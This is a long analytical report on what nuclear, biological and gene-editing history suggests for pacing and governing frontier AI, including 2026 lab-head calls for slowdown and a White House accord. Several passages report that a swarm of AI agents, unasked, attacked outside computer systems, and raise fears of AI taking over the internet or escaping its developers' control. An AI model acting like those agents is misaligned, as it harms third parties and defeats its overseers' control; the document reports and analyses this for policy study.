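Sharing benefits gives countries without an AI industry a reason to join an agreement, as help with reactors did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But a member can leave with what it has learned and built, as North Korea did. O'Keefe recognises that a country might take shared chips or model weights and then quit. Letting members use models over the internet would be safer, because the supplier could cut off a country that left. However, members would then depend on a foreign supplier, which might cut them off, or threaten to, for unrelated ends.

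Three of OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the agency as a guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and found that most of those discussing such an agency also stress its limits. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, software is harder to track than uranium, and AI changes faster than institutions do. Private companies also lead the field, having built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Private ownership is a lesser obstacle, because the IAEA inspects privately owned power stations too. Fujimoto and Benz describe a bigger one, the lack of any measurement that would show a model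 to be dangerous.

### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong framework

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the whole approach. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that chips, unlike enriched uranium and plutonium, do not meet this condition because people smuggle them, better methods reduce the need for them, and the few companies that dominate the supply chain will not do so forever.

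Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. A non-proliferation treaty needs a line between having the technology and not having it. If a slightly older, freely available model is good enough for most companies, criminals and armies, keeping the newest model from them achieves little. They would rather rely on bodies like those that set rules for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

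Horowitz and Kahn make a strong case against hoping to restrict AI permanently, but a weaker one against using chip controls to gain time, which they accept is possible. Aviation rules work because airlines and governments all want planes to land safely, and those rules were not designed for a country that expects to gain by ignoring them. Horowitz and Kahn also set aside superintelligence as unproven, while conceding that it could give its creator a lasting advantage. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely will find the nuclear comparison much more apt.

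Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, takes a position between the two. A nuclear-style regime may suit AI that could do great harm, takes large resources to acquire and needs physical equipment that others can monitor. If dangerous AI takes few resources to acquire, Vermeer thinks the rules for genetic engineering are a better guide. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed little computing suggests that the first kind of AI can become the second within a few years.

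Another RAND paper, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, focuses on the politics. In Hatz's account, it contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers likewise agree on what would make AI stable.

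Chip controls alone will not produce an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they treat China as the country to keep out. In a closer equivalent, the United States and China would jointly withhold their most dangerous models from everyone else. Chinese companies would then have to stop publishing the weights of their best models, which is how many of them win users abroad. The Soviet Union had no comparable commercial reason to share nuclear weapons. But the Chinese government already worries about models that find flaws in software, which gives it its own reason to limit who can download them.

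## Pauses by researchers and developers: from fission to AI

Governments have to learn that a technology is dangerous before they can restrict it, and the people developing it usually know first. Several times since 1939, researchers have tried to hold back their own work by keeping results secret or agreeing not to do certain experiments. One of these pauses collapsed within three months, while others lasted until formal rules replaced them.

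### Fission results in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, the physicist behind Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, began worrying about atomic bombs in 1933. Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) recounts that he patented the nuclear chain reaction and asked the British military to keep the patent secret. After the discovery of fission, he urged other physicists to keep their results secret too, with what Grace calls limited success.

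The most sensitive result was the number of neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits. Neutrons cause fission, so a chain reaction might be possible if each atom released two or more. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that such a reaction could lead to bombs. By March, Szilard's group at Columbia University and Joliot's had both detected these neutrons. Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, disliked secrecy but went along with it, and the Columbia physicists asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. British physicists were also willing to cooperate.

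Joliot refused. His team published its first paper on 18 March. When Szilard's allies asked for a delay, the team replied that the American press already had a related result. On 22 April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the German war office about nuclear explosives.

Joliot gained scientific priority by publishing, which mattered a great deal when rival teams were only days apart. He also had reason to doubt that everyone else would keep their results secret. His refusal was enough to end the attempt at secrecy, which had lasted less than three months. The Columbia physicists then had little left to keep secret, so they published too.

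Szilard had more success in 1940, after the war had begun. He persuaded Columbia to withhold Fermi's finding that graphite absorbs very few neutrons and so suited a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite in early 1941 and judged it unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because another German physicist had noticed the impurities and officials thought pure graphite would cost too much.

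In June 1940 two Californian physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could hold them back until after the war. Authors kept their original submission dates, so they no longer had to publish immediately to get credit. This system lasted until the Manhattan Project replaced it with military secrecy.

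### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses.

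The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, with lawyers and journalists present. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into rules, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

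Dozens of laboratories could have broken the moratorium, but they would have gained only a few months' lead and some scientific credit. The best-known early breach of the NIH rules came in 1977, when a San Francisco team racing several others to copy the gene for insulin, a valuable drug, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team later said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved tools. The NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg had feared.

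The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was using the new techniques in its secret germ weapons programme. The pause worked among scientists who published their results and depended on public grants, but it did not restrain the Soviet programme.

### Gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a gene-editing method developed in 2012, made it much easier to change the DNA of a human embryo. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create such a child until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. They supported continued laboratory research on embryos, as long as none were used to start a pregnancy.

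In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Hundreds of laboratories and fertility clinics probably had the skills to do something similar. He seems to have hoped for fame and national honour, and he argued that his work met ethical conditions that American experts had published in 2017, which were vague enough to allow that claim. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none stopped him or warned the public.

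The restraint of 2015 had lasted less than three years. In 2019 a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. The US Congress had already barred regulators from considering such treatments. Scientists called for a moratorium again in 2019, and organisers of a third summit in 2023 still considered the practice unacceptable. A third child came from He's project, but no one else is known to have produced a gene-edited baby by the end of 2025. By then, commercial interest was growing. Preventive, an American start-up, had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, though it said it would not attempt a pregnancy until research had shown the method was safe.

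### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The scientists asked researchers not to try to make mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for such work. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but had stopped.

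Only a few laboratories have the skills to try making mirror bacteria, and in 2024 the 38 scientists expected success to take at least a decade. A company might eventually use the bacteria to make long-lasting drugs cheaply. But chemists can already make small mirror molecules without them, and the scientists did not want to stop that work.

The pause has lasted almost two years. Scientists held follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The 2024 call is not binding, and its supporters still disagree about how much of the preparatory work to restrict. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, would be useful for research but would also remove a major obstacle to making a whole mirror bacterium. Nobody could have made one in the past two years anyway, so the fact that nobody has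 is weak evidence of restraint.

### What the lasting pauses had in common

| Pause | Who could do the work | Who had leverage over them | Gain from going first | Work still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few teams | Nobody | Scientific credit | Experiments, but not publication |
| Fission, 1940 | A few teams outside Germany | Journals | Little, since papers kept their dates | Experiments, in secret |
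| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Public funders | A few months' lead | Less risky experiments |
| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | Hundreds of laboratories and clinics | Funders, but not over private money | Fame | Research on embryos |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A few laboratories | Funders | Little for a decade | Mirror molecules |

A pause is easier to maintain in a small group because one defector can be enough to end it. If each of ten laboratories is 99 per cent likely to comply, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is about 90 per cent. With 300 laboratories it falls to about 5 per cent. But a small group failed in 1939, when Joliot had a lot to gain and nobody had leverage over him.

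A clear rule also helps. Paul Scharre illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's example of poison gas, in an excerpt from *Army of None* reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Enemies can follow a rule of "no gas" more easily than "some gas", which requires them to agree on how much, where and when. Berg's letter named the experiments to postpone, whereas the 2015 statement set conditions that He Jiankui could claim to have met.

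### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

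The AI letter proposed a fairly clear rule, but most of the people who signed it could not carry it out. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, had asked others to join them in postponing experiments they might have done themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the AI letter, and a pause just after GPT-4's release would have left OpenAI in the lead.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for this research and thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

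### The laboratory heads call for a slowdown

Amodei published that essay on 12 September 2026. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei gave two reasons for companies to improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

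Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (both quoted in Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

Unlike most of those who signed in 2023, these men could slow the frontier themselves. But they were asking for less. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, only taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

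1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Altman and Musk endorsed the general idea of going slower without committing to a date, a limit or a particular experiment they would give up. "Slower" is a matter of degree, like "some gas" in Schelling's example, which he thought was harder to agree on than "no gas".

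### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the pact's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

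The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have staff oversee them, hire an independent auditor to check that they worked, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. They did not promise to slow down, and Trump said the same day that the government would not limit AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

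| | Open letter, March 2023 | Laboratory heads, September 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who backed it | More than 30,000 people, few of them in charge of a leading laboratory | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind | Trump and the leaders of six companies |
| What it asked for | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Slower improvement, with no set rate | Controls, audits and board oversight |
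| What binds anyone | Nothing | Nothing, though Anthropic made one specific commitment | Nothing in law |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Mahmood points out that it does not legally require the companies to act. The signatories agreed only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Rugaber and colleagues add that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

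Seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already made this kind of promise in July 2023, when they gave the White House voluntary pledges on safety and security. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the pledges as a first step and said the administration would pursue legislation, but Congress never passed a general law on frontier AI under President Biden.

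Biologists followed the NIH rules partly because they needed NIH grants. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at an AI company can report it but cannot fine anyone. Nvidia could pressure developers by withholding chips, but doing so would reduce its own revenue.

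### What the companies have done since

OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and Altman said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. Anthropic has gone further. In late November Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

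Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days and can't make progress on the next one until the wait is over. A 14-day wait, like Anthropic's, would stretch each cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 per cent. Waits of 60 and 90 days would slow it by 40 and 50 per cent. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, even a 14-day wait would halve the pace, so the rule would matter most when AI was improving itself fastest. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

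These measures are more specific than anything in the accord, and outsiders could check them if they had enough access. They are also reversible, and only one company has adopted them.

### The case that a few firms can coordinate

Far fewer organisations can train a frontier AI model than can edit an embryo. If each of the three leading American companies were 90 per cent likely to keep to a slowdown, there would be a 73 per cent chance that all three did, by the same calculation as for the laboratories. Their leaders already agree in public that the danger is real, whereas Joliot and Szilard never quite agreed about the danger of publication. The companies could also continue safer work, such as selling their current models and studying how to control them.

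In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition spreads good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Funders had similar leverage over biologists, but here the leverage comes from scarce employees.

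Investors have not punished caution so far. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may be less patient if Anthropic loses customers because of a delay.

### The case that they can't

The gains from going first are much larger in AI than they were for any of the biologists. Mahmood describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down alone because all of them have spent so much and several are preparing to go public. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but did not delay the listing. *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved its listing into 2027. That leaves OpenAI freer to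 slow down for now. A listing does not legally oblige Anthropic to put profit first, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must also weigh its stated public purpose. But employees and investors who own shares will still watch the price.

Critics also question the leader's caution. Trent thinks a slower frontier would protect companies that are already ahead from competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic can raise other companies' standards but argues that it also spurs them to race to superintelligence. He does not think setting an example justifies the racing, since Amodei admits that a company can do so without being in the lead.

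The most familiar objection to a pause is that rivals abroad would gain ground. Amodei himself calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Trump said on the day of the accord that the race with China would have no "second place". But a six-week delay is only about a sixth of the eight-month lead that American models had over Chinese ones in the spring. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google is far smaller, so those two companies give it a more immediate reason not to wait, and one American rule could cover all three.

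Competition law makes it risky for the companies to write that rule themselves. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that the ban protected public safety. A judge could view an agreement among AI companies to release weaker models or delay releases in much the same way. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

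Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Customers have reason to fear that companies would use safety talks to fix prices or keep out newcomers. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, smaller AI companies were already unhappy that the government kept the rules of a voluntary framework private in August.

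A company can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done, or obey a limit that Congress sets. Companies may also lobby together for such a limit. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. Such a law would give the government the kind of leverage over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists, and it would apply equally to companies whose leaders do not want to slow down.

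## How far the comparison with AI holds

People who treat earlier technology races as a guide to AI are arguing by analogy. They rarely set out the steps, but the argument needs three premises:

1. Rivals ended or contained some earlier races.
2. They could do so because the technologies had certain features, such as parts that an outsider could count.
3. AI has those features too.

If all three are true, rivals can probably contain competition in AI in similar ways. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues briefly that the SALT agreements showed bitter rivals could cooperate on matters of survival, so people designing international rules for AI should learn from those agreements.

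If rivals have contained technology races without a certain feature, its absence from AI at most makes containment harder. Critics often argue that nobody can contain AI by the same means because it lacks the features that helped contain past races, but this follows only if those features were necessary.

### Few cases, remembered selectively

The first premise is true, but with so few cases it is hard to tell which features mattered. Suppose a researcher compares five past races and looks for a yes-or-no feature that all the contained ones share and the others lack. An irrelevant feature has a one in 32 chance of fitting all five by luck. If the researcher tries 40 such features, the chance that at least one will fit is 72 per cent.

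The past cases are also a biased sample, because we can study only races that the world survived. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 2 per cent every year since 1945, there would have been about a one in five chance of reaching 2026 without one. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. The good reputation of Cold War arms control probably depends partly on luck of this kind.

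People then choose which of the surviving cases to cite. ControlAI cites SALT, while the National Institute for Public Policy, arguing against arms control for AI, cites how Germany carried out the Treaty of Versailles. Zaidi and Dafoe think a less familiar case, the attempt to control aviation internationally between the world wars, may be the next best comparison after atomic energy. In 1932 France proposed putting heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations. It also proposed putting civil aviation under international control, because an air force could quickly turn airliners into bombers. The disarmament conference broke down two years later. Aircraft then had much in common with AI now, since private companies built them, they were commercially valuable, and their civilian and military versions were closely related.

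### Five technologies compared

This table compares the technologies side by side, which makes the second and third premises easier to test. Its entries are rough judgements, and someone who did not know how each race turned out might have filled in a few differently.

| | Battleships, 1922 | Nuclear weapons, 1972 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Gene splicing, 1975 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
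| Leading developers | Five navies | Two countries, with three far behind | A few countries | Dozens of laboratories | Three American companies, with Chinese ones months behind |
| Who controlled it | States | States | States | Universities, with public money | Companies |
| Could outsiders see it? | Yes | Missiles, but not warheads | No | Mostly, because scientists published | Data centres, but not what models can do |
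| Were civilian and military uses separate? | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Harm already witnessed | A world war | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Japanese attacks in China, little known then | None | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe |
| Did more capability stop adding advantage? | No | Largely, once retaliation was secure | A nuclear power gained little from any | Scientists competed for credit, not strength | Not so far |
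| What happened | Limits held for 14 years | Limits on some weapons while warheads multiplied | A ban, with massive Soviet cheating | A pause, then rules | Undecided |

Restraint worked with both battleships and gene splicing, although the two differ on almost every feature compared here. Governments counted battleships and signed a treaty, while biologists persuaded one another to pause and public funders then enforced rules. A technology that lacks a feature needed for one method of restraint may therefore still be restrained by another. AI developers cannot easily limit models the way governments limited battleships, because a model's abilities are hard to count, but we can infer little from that about whether a licensing law would work.

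Visibility comes closest to explaining the outcomes. Biological weapons were the hardest to see, and one party cheated on an enormous scale. With only four finished cases, this could be luck, but the connection is more believable because cheating is harder to catch when the weapons are easy to hide. AI falls between the extremes, since satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is training.

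Governments created some of these features. American companies did much of the Manhattan Project's industrial work under contract, and might have gone on to own reactors. Congress prevented this in 1946 by giving the government a monopoly on nuclear materials and the plants that made them, and did not let companies own reactors until 1954. Private companies likewise control AI because current law allows it. Changing that would be very expensive, and government ownership could make the race more military.

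### The list from 2021

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failure of the Baruch Plan, were careful to say where the comparison breaks down. They listed seven ways in which AI differs from early nuclear technology:

- Companies lead its development.
- More of the knowledge is public.
- It is already in wide commercial use, and newcomers can enter more easily.
- Its accident risks are harder to recognise, and can sound fantastic.
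- Those accidents are probably harder to prevent, because a bomb or a power station does not adapt to its surroundings.
- Other countries find it harder to check what a developer is doing without disrupting industry.
- There is no obvious point at which more of it stops being strategically useful.

They added four differences in historical setting. The negotiators of 1946 had just come through a catastrophic war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities. The great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, and their interests conflicted more directly.

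The last two differences make agreement on AI easier. The United States and China traded more than $500 billion worth of goods in 2024, whereas American trade with the Soviet Union was tiny. These ties give each country ways to hurt the other, as their dispute over chips shows, but both would lose a lot from a complete break.

Two of the seven differences have shrunk since Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in March 2021. The leading American laboratories now keep most of their training methods secret, although many Chinese ones still publish their models. Losing control of AI also seems less far-fetched now that the heads of several leading companies have warned of it and those companies' AI agents have broken into other people's computers.

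### A product that companies release

The political scientist Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". At a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026, several argued that this slogan obscures the most important fact about AI, that the US government is not its main builder. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), an account of the meeting, puts the cost of the original project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion.

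Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful in one respect, which is that a single person can hold great power over either technology. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress want to limit it. Gibbons sees similar reasons to worry about individuals holding such power over AI.

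But a missile does what its owner ordered within half an hour, while a released AI model does harm later, when strangers misuse it. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that people can use widely and improve.

Encryption software is a closer precedent for the public release of AI models. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of its restrictions. A downloadable AI model can spread in much the same way, but one that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to control because the developer can withdraw it.

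In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) conclude that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. They would rather limit what countries do with AI than try to stop its spread, and point to agreements on space and cyberspace. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither country would steal business secrets by hacking.

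These are also analogies, with the same weaknesses. The space treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower much wanted. Chinese commercial hacking declined for a while after the 2015 promise, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Klyman and Piliero's most useful idea is probably the rule on responsibility, because it would give governments a reason to supervise their own AI companies even if no one could inspect the models.

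Private ownership also affects the experts. The physicists and strategists who argued for limits on missile defence mostly worked for governments, universities or government-funded institutes. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests, which could distort the debate about safety. AI experts have issued public warnings, as the nuclear scientists did, but a government will find it harder to judge a warning from someone who owns shares in one of the companies.

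### Advantage without a plateau

Once a country could be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more warheads added little. In 1968 the American defence department estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets in the Soviet Union would destroy 76 per cent of its industry and kill 30 per cent of its population. Doubling the number of warheads would raise these figures to 77 and 39 per cent. At that level a rival could hide a few dozen extra warheads without changing much, so both sides could accept imperfect verification.

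Nobody has found a similar plateau for AI, and Horowitz and Kahn note that it becomes more useful gradually. A lead in AI might even grow, since better models help researchers build the next ones.

However, a plateau is neither sufficient nor necessary for containing a race. The superpowers had reached theirs by 1968 but kept adding warheads for almost two more decades. Battleships had no plateau. The engineer Frederick Lanchester argued in 1916 that a force's fighting strength rises with the square of its numbers. By that rule, the 5:3 naval ratio gave the United States a 25 to 9 advantage over Japan, and each extra ship added more strength than the one before. The treaty still held for 14 years because ships took years to build and everybody could see them.

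The missing plateau therefore matters most when progress is also fast and easy to hide. If a small amount of cheating can bring a large advantage, the other side has to be able to notice it early or catch up quickly. Both were possible with battleships, but an AI developer might gain a decisive lead in months, and overhead images of its building would not reveal the work inside.

### No flash to announce it

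Hiroshima showed everyone that the atomic bomb existed and what it could do. Later steps were harder to recognise, even with good instruments. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that in September 1949 American aircraft fitted with filter papers collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, yet some senior officials still did not believe that the US monopoly was over. No comparable instrument will detect a superintelligence, and experts may argue for months about whether a new model counts as one.

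Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the Washington meeting, suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It may spread through armies and economies as electricity did, changing a great deal without a single event that everybody remembers. If so, AI may never produce a shock like the one that made radical proposals respectable in 1946.

Restraint has sometimes come without a shock. Biologists paused gene splicing before it had hurt anyone, and governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. But in those cases people gave up little. There is no good example of rivals giving up something they badly wanted only because harm was forecast.

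### A danger to the developer itself

The worst accident with AI may harm the people who build it. The Modern War Institute argues that the alignment problem has no nuclear equivalent, because nuclear security depends on controlling people, while AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them. Nuclear weapons, even the doomsday machine that people feared during the Cold War, have no will of their own.

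In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it almost certainly could not, and the project continued. AI developers have no comparable calculation to settle whether their technology could cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because its harms are uncertain and would spread from one system to another. If the theory was right, a country that launched a successful first strike might starve even if nobody fired back. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the theory had influenced him. The Pentagon accepted in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible but said that this only confirmed existing American policy.

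A simple example shows why belief matters. Suppose a government assigns a value of 100 to controlling superintelligence itself, −100 to a rival controlling it, 0 to nobody having it, and −1,000 to anyone losing control of it. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the value the government can expect on average.

| Chance that the winner loses control | It races, rival stops | Both race | It stops, rival races | Both stop |
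|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | −50 | −145 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | −100 | −190 | 0 |

If the chance of losing control of superintelligence is 5 per cent, the government does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if they stopped. At 10 per cent, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. The change comes at about 9 per cent, where the danger of losing control outweighs the benefit of winning. Above that level, neither government would want to build superintelligence alone, so they do not need to punish cheating and only need to convince each other that they believe in the danger.

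If one government believes the figure is 10 per cent and the other believes it is 5 per cent, the second will race, and the first will then do better to race too. At either figure, a government loses less by racing if it expects its rival to race. The danger AI poses to those who build it could therefore make it easier to contain than any weapon in the table of technologies, or it could make no difference.

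Convincing a rival of the danger will be difficult, because a country that is behind has a reason to exaggerate it. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Chinese officials could say much the same about warnings from American companies that are ahead. A government would be more believable if it gave something up because of the danger, for instance by delaying a system it wanted.

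### What an imperfect comparison is good for

Hatz offers the most systematic defence of the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and found more in their reference lists. The review included works mainly about AI risks or governance that explicitly drew on nuclear history or theory. It excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI. The remaining 43 works covered the early years of a technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

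Hatz mainly argues that these works use the comparison in three ways that do not depend on close similarity. First, they borrow concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the security dilemma with economists' models of patent races, and found that investment in safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Second, they learn what not to do, sometimes from a difference between the two cases. Third, they make bold proposals respectable, as when people cite the plans of 1946 to support international control of AI.

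The review is good evidence of how scholars use the comparison but weak evidence that the comparison helps, because Hatz deliberately selected works that drew recommendations from it. And if similarities are treated as models and differences as warnings, no discovery could count against the analogy. Horowitz and Kahn make the practical objection that working on an atomic agency for AI takes effort away from more promising work. The third use can also serve either side, since people can cite the Manhattan Project to make a national sprint look respectable or the Baruch Plan to do the same for international control.

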